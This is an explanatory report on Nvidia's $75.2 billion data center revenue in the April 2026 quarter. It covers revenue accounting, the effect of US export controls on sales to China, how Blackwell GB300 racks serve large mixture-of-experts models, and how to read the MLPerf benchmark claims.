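# Nvidia's $75.2 billion data center revenue and Blackwell demand in the April 2026 quarter

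## What Nvidia's data center revenue counts

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors for artificial intelligence and the machines, network equipment and software used with them. In the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, its data center revenue was $75.246 billion, up 92% from a year earlier and 21% from the previous quarter. Data centers accounted for about 92% of the company's total revenue of $81.615 billion. The remaining $6.369 billion came from what Nvidia now calls edge computing, which includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and radio base stations. Nvidia announced the results on 20 May 2026 in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing to the US securities regulator.

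### What Nvidia sells to data centers

The central product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia first built GPUs to draw the images in video games, but neural networks, the mathematical models behind modern AI, need the same kind of parallel arithmetic. Nvidia also sells CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run ordinary programs), chips that manage data traffic, and the switches, adapters and cables that join thousands of processors together. The hardware typically reaches customers as modules, subsystems or "rack-scale systems" (cabinets of machines wired to work as one computer), according to the company's annual report for the year to January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Much of the software comes with the hardware, and Nvidia sells licences for some of the rest. A single sale can range from one module to a room full of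 racks, so the revenue figure is a poor guide to how many chips Nvidia shipped.

Customers use this equipment for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question, write a program or carry out a task. It continues for as long as people use the model, and the computing it needs rises with use. Nvidia states in its annual report that inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload. But it gives no revenue for either, and the same machines can do both, so nobody outside the company can divide the $75.2 billion between the two.

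### From the foundry to the AI developer

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Foundries, mainly TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble, test and package the final products. Nvidia records its payments to these firms as costs.

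Revenue comes one step later, when Nvidia sells to the buyers it calls direct customers in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the fuller quarterly report. These include server makers, distributors, system integrators, some cloud companies and some AI developers. Indirect customers buy Nvidia products through direct customers, and they also include cloud companies and AI developers, along with ordinary businesses and public bodies. A cloud company may therefore order from Nvidia or order servers from a manufacturer that has bought Nvidia's processors.

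Nvidia's revenue is the price that the direct customer pays to Nvidia. The server maker's markup, the building, the electricity supply and the rent that a cloud later charges all belong in other companies' accounts. An AI developer such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is at the end of this chain. During Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that Nvidia would support Anthropic's growth through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave and others. Anthropic's payments to those clouds may be the reason they place orders, but the payments are not Nvidia revenue. Adding Nvidia's sales to the cloud companies' capital spending would count many of the same machines twice.

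The chain also affects the geographic figures, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $12.0 billion of the quarter's total, though the machines may have gone to other countries.

### When a sale becomes revenue

Under the accounting policy in its annual report, Nvidia records revenue from a product when control of it passes to the customer. Payment is generally due shortly after delivery. Nvidia spreads revenue from support contracts and extended warranties over the service period, and it deducts rebates and expected returns. The spreading has little effect at this scale, since deferred revenue, which Nvidia has billed or received but not yet earned, was $3.1 billion at the end of April, or about 4% of one quarter's sales. The $75.2 billion therefore mostly reflects what Nvidia delivered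 to direct customers during the 13-week quarter.

On 26 April, customers still owed Nvidia $40.7 billion, equal to 45 days of sales. Nvidia (2026) put the amount at $63.1 billion in its results for the following quarter.

More important for judging demand, Nvidia's revenue includes systems that are not yet running. A rack that reaches a cloud company two days before the quarter closes adds its whole price to that quarter, even if it then waits months for a power connection. A processor that a server maker has bought but not yet built into a machine also counts. Nvidia warns that shortages of data centers, energy or capital could delay its customers' deployments, and it lists the stock held by distributors and server makers among the things that can lead it to misjudge demand. The revenue figure also does not depend on whether the eventual user earns anything from the machine. But an order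 for delivery next year adds nothing to revenue now, however firm it is.

Data center revenue measures purchases by the first buyer in the chain. Those purchases can run far ahead of use for one or two quarters, but they are very unlikely to do so for several years, because buyers would stop buying.

### The fiscal calendar and the growth rates

Nvidia ends its fiscal year on the last Sunday in January and numbers it by the calendar year in which it ends. Its first quarter of fiscal 2027 therefore ran from 26 January to 26 April 2026, and "the April 2026 quarter" is a less confusing name for it.

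Data center revenue grew 92% year on year, from $39.112 billion in the April 2025 quarter to $75.246 billion in the April 2026 quarter. Both quarters had thirteen weeks, so their length does not distort the rate. The January 2027 quarter will have fourteen, and the extra week will distort its growth rate by adding nearly 8% to the selling time. A year-on-year rate depends as much on the old quarter as on the new one, and the April 2025 quarter was unusual because of new limits on sales to China.

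Sequential growth compares a quarter with the one just before it. Revenue in the January 2026 quarter was $62.314 billion, which gives the 21%. This rate is more current than the annual one, but it depends more on the timing of a few large deliveries. If it held for four quarters, revenue would grow by about 113% in a year, compared with 92% over the previous four, so growth was speeding up. It was also speeding up in dollar terms, with $12.9 billion of the year's $36.1 billion increase coming in the last quarter.

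### Two ways of dividing the figure

Until May 2026, Nvidia split data center revenue by product into compute and networking. Compute covered processors and the systems built on them. Networking covered the equipment that connects them, including NVLink, Nvidia's own link between GPUs. Under that split, compute revenue in the April 2026 quarter was $60.4 billion, up 77% from a year earlier, and networking revenue was $14.8 billion, up 199%.

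With the April results, Nvidia began dividing data center revenue by type of customer, while still giving compute and networking figures for comparison. Hyperscale is revenue from public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. ACIE, short for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, covers all other data center customers, including government-backed buyers. As first reported, the two categories were almost equal in size. Each can include both compute and networking revenue. For example, revenue from a rack sold to Microsoft includes both, but all of it counts as Hyperscale.

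The company also merged its smaller markets. It used to report gaming, professional visualization and automotive alongside data centers, and it now groups devices of these kinds under edge computing. The data center total seems unchanged, since the restated figure for the January quarter is the same $62.3 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported in February 2026.

On the earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Jensen Huang, then chief executive, why Nvidia had changed its reporting. Huang answered that the business had grown large and varied enough to need a clearer description, and that Nvidia sells to hyperscalers and other customers in quite different ways. Huang counted only five or six hyperscalers, which have the engineers to design their own chips and assemble their own data centers. The rest of the market is potentially about 250,000 companies, most of which want to buy a complete,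 working system and would not know how to build one.

That is a fair account of how the selling differs. The new division also fit an argument Huang made on the same call. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked whether Nvidia could grow faster than the hyperscalers' capital spending, a common worry among investors because so much of Nvidia's revenue depends on those few budgets. Huang said it should, citing the existence of the second category. Reporting the two categories separately lets Nvidia show investors the second one's revenue every quarter.

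ACIE is a rough measure of demand outside the largest technology companies because Nvidia classifies revenue by who operates the data center rather than who uses it. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research asked where Nvidia places the "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI processors. Huang confirmed that they belong to ACIE, explaining that they do not design chips and that they buy much as a large enterprise does. Kress said that revenue from AI clouds had more than tripled over the year but gave no dollar amount, so an outsider cannot tell how much of ACIE comes from factories, banks and governments and how much from neoclouds, whose customers may be the same AI developers that rent from the hyperscalers. Hyperscale revenue can also include demand from other industries, such as a carmaker renting GPUs from Amazon's public cloud.

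### The accounting segments

The notes to Nvidia's accounts also divide revenue between two operating segments, Compute & Networking and Graphics. Compute & Networking includes automotive products as well as data center ones, so despite its name it is not the sum of the old compute and networking lines. Graphics includes GPUs for games, PCs and workstations. The two segments add up to the same total as the newer market platforms.

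| Revenue, $ million | April 2026 quarter | January 2026 quarter | April 2025 quarter | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 75,246 | 62,314 | 39,112 | 92% |
| Edge computing | 6,369 | 5,813 | 4,950 | 29% |
| Compute & Networking segment | 74,550 | 61,651 | 39,589 | 88% |
| Graphics segment | 7,065 | 6,476 | 4,473 | 58% |
| Total | 81,615 | 68,127 | 44,062 | 85% |

Data center revenue in the April 2026 quarter exceeded revenue for the whole Compute & Networking segment by $696 million, even though that segment also includes automotive sales. At least that much data center revenue must therefore be in the Graphics segment. It may come from graphics cards for servers, but Nvidia does not explain the overlap. The amount is under 1% of data center revenue and does not change any conclusion about growth. However, the 88% and 92% growth rates cover slightly different revenue,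 so a comparison across sources should not mix them.

### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of the products sold. In the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia had revenue of $81,615 million and a cost of revenue of $20,458 million, which left a gross profit of $61,157 million and a gross margin of 74.9%. The cost of revenue includes wafers, memory and other components, assembly and testing, tariffs, shipping, warranties, and write-downs of inventory that Nvidia does not expect to sell at a profit. It excludes research and development, which cost another $6.3 billion, as well as sales staff and administration.

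The 74.9% gross margin follows GAAP, the generally accepted accounting principles that American companies must use. Nvidia also publishes non-GAAP figures, which exclude certain items. Its non-GAAP gross margin is 75.0% because it leaves out $75 million of costs, most of them related to acquisitions. Net income differs much more between the two measures. It is $58.3 billion under GAAP and $45.5 billion on a non-GAAP basis, mainly because the GAAP figure includes $15.9 billion of gains on shares that Nvidia holds in other companies.

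Starting with the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia's non-GAAP figures count stock-based pay as an expense. Earlier figures excluded it, and the company has restated past quarters to match. The restatement lowered the January 2026 quarter's non-GAAP gross margin from 75.2% to 75.1% and its earnings per share from $1.62 to $1.59. The margin changed little because most stock-based pay goes to researchers and sales staff, and only $68 million of the April quarter's $1.9 billion was included in the cost of revenue.

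These margins are for the whole company. Nvidia publishes none for data centers, but its segment accounts allow a rough bound. Compute & Networking had $21.2 billion of costs, which combine product costs and research. If all of that had been product cost, the segment's gross margin would have been 71.5%. If those costs instead included all the research and overhead that Nvidia divides between its two segments, the margin would have been around 78% or 79%. The data center margin probably lies between those figures, and it cannot be very far from the company's 75% because data centers supply 92% of revenue.

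## The April 2025 quarter and the loss of sales to China

Nvidia measures its 92% growth against the April 2025 quarter, which ended eighteen days after the US government restricted exports of one of the company's main products. In May 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported $39.1 billion of data center revenue for that quarter, up 10% from the previous quarter and 73% from a year earlier. Blackwell, its newest processor generation, was still early in its growth. Huang said the NVL72, a Blackwell system that fills a rack, was in full-scale production across server makers and cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had begun renting out Blackwell machines. Nvidia was also still selling the previous generation, Hopper, including the H20, a reduced version designed primarily for China.

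### The H20 rule and the $4.5 billion charge

Nvidia created the H20 in response to earlier export controls. In August 2022 the US began to require licences for sending Nvidia's strongest data center processors to China, and in October 2023 it added other products above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia could still sell the H20 because it fell below those thresholds. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth (how fast a processor can read its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it can exchange data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The requirement applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to a group of other countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them.

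Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20 products earlier in the quarter, nearly 12% of its data center revenue. The rule stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. With those shipments, H20 sales would have been $7.1 billion, about 17% of $41.6 billion in data center revenue. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $45.0 billion for the following quarter, after an expected loss of about $8.0 billion in H20 sales.

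The $4.5 billion charge is separate from these lost sales. Nvidia orders parts and manufacturing capacity long before it sells the finished product, and it often cannot cancel. When demand for the H20 fell away, Nvidia had unsold stock and commitments to buy more from its suppliers, and the chip had few obvious buyers outside China. The company therefore booked a charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations, which lowered gross margin to 60.5% but did not reduce revenue or affect the 92% figure.

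### Growth without China

Excluding $4.6 billion of H20 sales, Nvidia's data center revenue was $34.5 billion in the April 2025 quarter. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data center products to China in the April 2026 quarter, so that quarter's $75.2 billion requires no similar adjustment. On this basis, revenue grew 118%. On Nvidia's May 2026 call, the analyst Ben Reitzes put growth outside China at "about 120%", and Huang did not dispute the number.

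If all the H20 revenue was in compute, excluding it from the April 2025 quarter raises compute growth from 77% to about 105%. Networking still grew much faster, at 199%.

The 118% growth rate depends on three assumptions. The first is that Nvidia would have sold just as much to everyone else in early 2025 if the H20 had not existed. That may be slightly wrong, since the H20 could have used wafers, memory or assembly capacity that other products needed, in which case the base without China should be higher and the growth rate lower. The second is that the H20 was Nvidia's whole data center business in China, so revenue from any other equipment sold there remains in both quarters' figures. The third, and most doubtful, is that Chinese companies did not replace the missing processors by using Nvidia hardware in other countries.

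Adding the blocked $2.5 billion in H20 sales to the base would raise it to $41.6 billion and reduce growth to 81%, but that figure mostly reflects the damage from the rule, because it compares a quarter of uninterrupted H20 sales with one in which Nvidia sold no AI processors to China. The data center business actually grew 92%, though the 118% figure is a better guide to demand outside China.

### Revenue from customers headquartered in China

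Nvidia reported $4.55 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, in the April 2026 quarter. That was 5.6% of the company's total, down from $9.66 billion, or 22%, a year earlier. Nvidia had this revenue even though no Hopper data center products went to China that quarter and the US did not allow Blackwell processors to go there.

The figure covers everything Nvidia sells, including products the export controls didn't cover, such as GPUs for games and workstations, which the company could still ship. Nvidia also keeps a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong warehouses and distributes them from there. Because the figure is based on where customers are headquartered, a Hong Kong distributor's purchases of graphics cards could add to the Chinese total even if it sold the cards in another country.

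Some of the $4.55 billion may be data center networking. Nvidia's forecasts exclude "Data Center compute revenue" from China, a narrower category than data center revenue, and the company describes export controls on networking products as something the US might impose. Nvidia could therefore still be selling switches and cables to Chinese data centers.

Nvidia does not break down the $4.55 billion Chinese figure by product. If all of it came from edge computing products, customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong would have accounted for 71% of Nvidia's worldwide sales in that category. This is possible, since distributors buy for other markets, but the share is high enough that the figure probably includes some data center equipment.

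Without the H20, revenue from customers headquartered in China would have been about $5.06 billion in the April 2025 quarter, so the rest of Nvidia's business with them shrank by only about 10% over the following year. This assumes that the direct buyers of the H20 were headquartered in China, because Nvidia would have recorded an H20 sold through a Taiwanese server maker under Taiwan. If half of the remaining Chinese revenue was data center equipment in both years, removing it would raise growth outside China from 118% to about 128%. In this respect, the simple correction is more likely to understate growth than to overstate it.

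A bigger gap in the accounts concerns Chinese companies that use Nvidia processors without buying them. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that these companies have rented computing power in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to train AI models. Nvidia records revenue from such machines under the direct customer's country, even if the processors are later smuggled into China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell. Those patterns cannot show how many processors the developers used or where the processors were. Some of the growth "outside China" was almost certainly Chinese demand, but the amount cannot be calculated from Nvidia's filing.

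### Licences from August 2025 to November 2026

The US began granting licences for some H20 sales to China in August 2025. US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, though it did not publish a regulation requiring this. By then the Chinese government had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied, and was discouraging companies from buying it. The licences had produced only about $50 million of revenue by the October 2025 quarter, according to a summary of Nvidia's filing by Game Industry Library (2025). In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Kress said that sizable orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

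In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger Hopper processor. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass independent testing in the US.

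Because of the testing requirement, Nvidia had to bring the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the US for inspection and pay a 25% import tariff before sending it to China. This route gave the US government a legal way to collect its share of the sale. It also added to Chinese worries about hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

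The US government issued the first H200 licences in February 2026, for small quantities. By May it had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget reported that buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Nvidia had no H200 revenue from the programme when it announced its April results. It had left Chinese data center compute out of its February forecast of $78.0 billion in total revenue, and it beat that forecast by $3.6 billion without selling any AI processors to China.

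Deliveries of the H200 started slowly. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress said H200 shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1% of data center revenue for the July quarter. Data center revenue was $89 billion, so these shipments brought in less than $0.9 billion. They earned a lower margin than the company average.

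Around the same time, Beijing approved its first imports, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the October 2026 quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue.

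On 17 November Kress, who had been interim chief executive since Huang resigned five days earlier, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators that it put compliance first, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia had also just set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

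Chinese import policy alone may have been a sufficient reason. Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion divided by that many chips is $4,000 each, far below any likely price for an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold to China, or the count is too high. If Nvidia still owns them, a dispute between governments is again holding up its stock, but the H200 should be easier to sell elsewhere than the H20 because it was not designed mainly for China.

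In the October quarter, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110%, which implies about $51.2 billion a year earlier, when H20 sales were negligible. Without the $2.4 billion from China, growth was about 105%. Reported growth rose from 92% in April to 110% in October because the H20 loss dropped out of the comparison. Excluding these China sales, growth slowed from 118% to 105%, although the annual increase in dollars grew from $40.7 billion to about $54 billion.

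On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced US chips in overseas data centers. Nvidia's accounts record the demand from such use under other countries. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any.

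The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10% to 14% of four quarters of data center revenue at the October level. Kress replied that the rule would not affect revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same processors. This is plausible as long as Nvidia cannot meet all its orders. In August Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of its next fiscal year, in January 2028. If supply catches up sooner, the lost Chinese demand will start to affect revenue.

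Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the January 2027 quarter. The company said it is again assuming no data center compute revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

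## How Blackwell systems work and how their sales grew, May 2025 to April 2026

With the H20 gone, nearly all of Nvidia's data center growth after April 2025 came from Blackwell. Hopper brought in only about $2 billion of the $51.2 billion in data center revenue in the October 2025 quarter, according to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). By then the leading product was the GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs to work as one machine.

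### From one GPU to a rack

Chipmaking equipment can print only a limited area of silicon at a time, and Hopper was already close to that limit. For Blackwell, Nvidia put two dies (pieces of silicon) of about the maximum size in one package. The link between them carries 10 terabytes a second, which is fast enough for software to treat the pair as a single GPU.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit beside the dies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. The reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can read about 8 terabytes a second.

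Using fewer bits per number also saves time. Developers used to store most parameters in 16 bits and later in 8, and Blackwell can calculate with 4. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, which is too coarse on its own, so Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor that fits those values to the block's range. A model in NVFP4 needs little more than a quarter of the memory it would at 16 bits. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the GB300 trains models with NVFP4 seven times as fast as the H100, a Hopper processor, does with 8-bit numbers, and with 16-bit accuracy. That comparison combines the gains from the chip and the shorter format.

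The rack has 18 trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each. Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, which lets every GPU exchange data directly with every other. In a typical Hopper server, only eight GPUs shared such a link. Copper cables can carry NVLink's fast signals only a short distance, so Nvidia packs all 72 GPUs into one rack, which draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts. That is around ten times as much as a rack of ordinary servers draws, and it produces too much heat for fans to remove from such a small space. Instead, liquid flows through metal plates on the processors and carries the heat to the building's cooling system. A buyer therefore needs a data center with the right plumbing and power supply to use the rack.

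### Why large models need many linked GPUs

The rack suits a common design for large models called a mixture of experts. In most layers of such a model, a router sends each token to only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and the router picks eight.

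This saves arithmetic but not memory. A system that serves hundreds of people at once needs nearly every expert for somebody, so the GPUs must hold all the experts and read almost all of them at every step. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 gigabytes, which is too much for a single GPU. If eight GPUs share the model, each reads 42 gigabytes per step, which takes a little over 5 milliseconds. With 72 GPUs, each reads less than 5 gigabytes, which takes about 0.6 milliseconds. Nvidia uses this technique, which it calls wide expert parallelism, when a service has to respond quickly.

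Spreading the experts over more GPUs also creates more traffic between them. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 layers with experts, and in each one a token's data must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back, which makes 116 exchanges per token. If slower links added just 50 microseconds to each exchange, the total delay would be nearly 6 milliseconds per token, enough to cancel the benefit of using more GPUs. Both calculations are simplified, since real software overlaps some of the reading with the traffic, but they show why it matters that the 72 GPUs share one fast link.

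Long reasoning adds to the memory problem. For every conversation, the system stores intermediate results for each earlier token and rereads them to write the next one. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers therefore uses far more memory than one that answers immediately. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of HBM, compared with 2.3 terabytes in a server with eight of the same GPUs.

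A small model that fits on one GPU gains little from any of this, so the rack's advantage depends on what customers run.

### What changed from GB200 to GB300

The GB300 is an upgrade of the GB200, the first Blackwell rack. Nvidia lists it as having 1.5 times the GB200's peak NVFP4 computing speed, 1.5 times its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity and twice its speed in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The added memory and faster attention matter most for long inputs. In tests with 128,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, each token cost up to 1.5 times as much on the GB200 as on the GB300, according to Converge Digest.

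The gain on shorter tasks was smaller. In a September 2025 benchmark with DeepSeek-R1, the GB300 produced 45% more tokens per GPU than the GB200 when it could process requests in any order, and 25% more when it had to meet limits on response time. Those gains alone can't easily explain why revenue nearly doubled.

The upgrade from GB200 to GB300 made it easy for Nvidia to keep selling. The two racks share an architecture, software and physical footprint, so customers could install GB300 systems where they had planned for GB200 systems. Huang said in August 2025 that the earlier move from eight linked GPUs to 72 had been "extremely hard to do".

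### Sales by quarter

The compute figures below for the three middle quarters are data center revenue minus networking revenue. The April 2025 figure is calculated from compute's 77% growth over the year.

| Quarter | Data center revenue | Change from previous quarter | Compute revenue | Product event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | 10% | about $34 billion | Blackwell growing, H20 sales stopped |
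| July 2025 | about $41 billion | about 5% | about $34 billion | First production shipments of GB300 |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 25% | $43 billion | GB300 overtakes GB200 |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | 22% | about $51 billion | Rack systems reach two-thirds of data center revenue |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | 21% | $60.4 billion | 300 series drives growth |

Blackwell revenue grew 17% in the July 2025 quarter, though a $4 billion fall in H20 revenue makes the quarter look weak. The analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated Blackwell revenue at about $27 billion, up from about $23 billion. Nvidia began production shipments of the GB300 that quarter, but its manufacturing partners converted their factories to build it only in late July and early August. By late August they were building about 1,000 racks a week. Kress also said that Blackwell Ultra had generated "tens of billions" during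 the quarter, which is hard to reconcile with that timetable or with Rasgon's estimate. She may have meant Blackwell as a whole.

The GB300 supplied roughly two-thirds of Blackwell revenue in the October quarter. Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). Data center revenue grew by another $11 billion in the January 2026 quarter, and Grace Blackwell racks of both versions accounted for about two-thirds of the total, or $41 billion to $42 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

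Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes growth in the April 2026 quarter to the ramp of "Blackwell 300 products" and to demand for networking. Compute revenue rose 18% from the previous quarter and contributed about $26 billion of the $36 billion year-over-year increase.

Compute sales rose by about $9 billion in the October quarter, $8 billion in the January quarter and $9 billion in the April quarter, so their growth rate fell from about 27% to 18%. Total data center revenue grew faster because of networking. Huang ended the May 2026 call by saying that demand had "gone parabolic", but revenue alone doesn't show whether it had. The steady dollar increases in compute sales could mean that factories were adding capacity at a fairly constant pace and customers were buying all the output, or that demand itself was growing steadily.

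### The claim of 2.7 times the throughput

Kress said in May 2026 that software and other improvements had raised the GB300's throughput 2.7 times in six months and cut its cost per token by 60%. The claim is based on MLPerf Inference, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the tests' main "closed" division, participants run the same models under common rules on accuracy and response time. MLCommons published version 6.0 of the results on 1 April 2026.

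The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1 in the "server" test, in which requests arrive at irregular times and the system must answer within set limits. In the "offline" test, all the work is available from the start and only total output counts. Nvidia gives these results for the same GB300 hardware six months apart:

| Test | Tokens per second per GPU, September 2025 | Tokens per second per GPU, April 2026 | Gain | Implied cut in cost per token |
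|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 times | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 times | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 times | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 times | 17% |

The 2.7-fold gain is real, but it is the largest of the four results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a "dense" model that uses all its parameters for every token, gained much less.

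Nvidia calculates the cost figure by assuming that an hour on the rack costs the same as before and dividing that cost by the higher output. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page notes that token cost "is not an official MLPerf metric". A customer who rents the rack at a higher price than six months earlier would save less.

Much of the gain came from reducing the throughput the GB300 lost when it had to meet the response limits. On DeepSeek-R1, that loss fell from half of offline throughput in September 2025 to 18% by April 2026. Nvidia credits fewer, faster kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) and a better division of the attention work among GPUs. Further gains of this size on the same model seem unlikely, because the server result is now close to the offline one.

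Nebius, an AI cloud company, achieved the 2.7-fold result. CoreWeave, another AI cloud company, doubled its server throughput on the same model and hardware over the same six months. Two of Nvidia's customers could therefore reproduce most of the improvement, though both are specialists with a strong incentive to tune their systems for the test.

Kress also said that Nvidia had swept every benchmark. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* counts 24 participating organizations, but few of them competed head to head. The new tests included GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model that is also a mixture of experts (MLCommons, 2026). Only Nvidia's platform had results for every new model and test. AMD, its main rival in GPUs, entered neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026). Google did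 not enter its latest AI chip. An AMD representative told Kim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, that the company intends to submit DeepSeek results.

Nvidia's lead was modest where AMD did compete, on models that fit comfortably in eight GPUs. On Llama 2 70B, a much smaller dense model, AMD says eight of its MI355X processors reached 92% of the throughput of eight Nvidia B300s (Blackwell Ultra GPUs in an ordinary server) in the offline test, 93% in the server test and 104% in a faster interactive test. On GPT-OSS 120B, they reached 91% in the offline test and 82% in the server test. Nvidia's strongest results are on a model too large to run efficiently on eight GPUs, and AMD has no MLPerf result for that model.

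The tests also show roughly how much keeping GPUs in one rack helps. Nvidia's platform set a record with 288 GPUs in four racks, which together produced about 2.49 million tokens a second in the offline test and 1.56 million in the server test. Throughput per GPU was 12% lower than the best single-rack result in the offline test and 33% lower in the server test. Different tuning may explain part of the gap, but throughput per GPU appears to fall when work has to cross between racks under time limits.

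### An independent benchmark

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs its own test, InferenceX, on close to 1,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave the firm access to the GB300 racks and other servers, and SemiAnalysis thanks Nvidia staff for their help, so the test is not fully independent of Nvidia.

A GPU produces far fewer tokens in total when each user receives them faster. On DeepSeek-R1, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, one GB300 GPU produces 12,350 tokens a second if each user receives 95 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison*. If each user receives 240 tokens a second, the same GPU produces 961, and the cost per million tokens rises from $0.052 to $0.67. The GPUs read the model's parameters once for all the users they serve together, so serving a few users very quickly leaves most of the computing power idle.

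This is why comparisons between Blackwell and Hopper vary so much. In Nvidia's own September 2025 test, the GB300 had about five times the throughput per GPU of a Hopper system, though MLCommons had not verified the Hopper result. Converge Digest reported that SemiAnalysis found up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt, and *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) cites a gain of up to 100 times over an H100. These figures can all be true, as the largest multiples probably come from high speeds per user, where eight linked Hopper GPUs perform poorly, and from 4-bit numbers, which Hopper cannot process directly. Five times is the better guide for a customer who cares mostly about total output.

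Software can matter even more than the chip. With multi-token prediction, a model predicts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, using computing power that would otherwise sit idle. jianyuh reports that this cut the GB300's cost per million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11 at 150 tokens a second per user. If a comparison uses the technique on only one of two machines, most of the difference in results comes from the technique.

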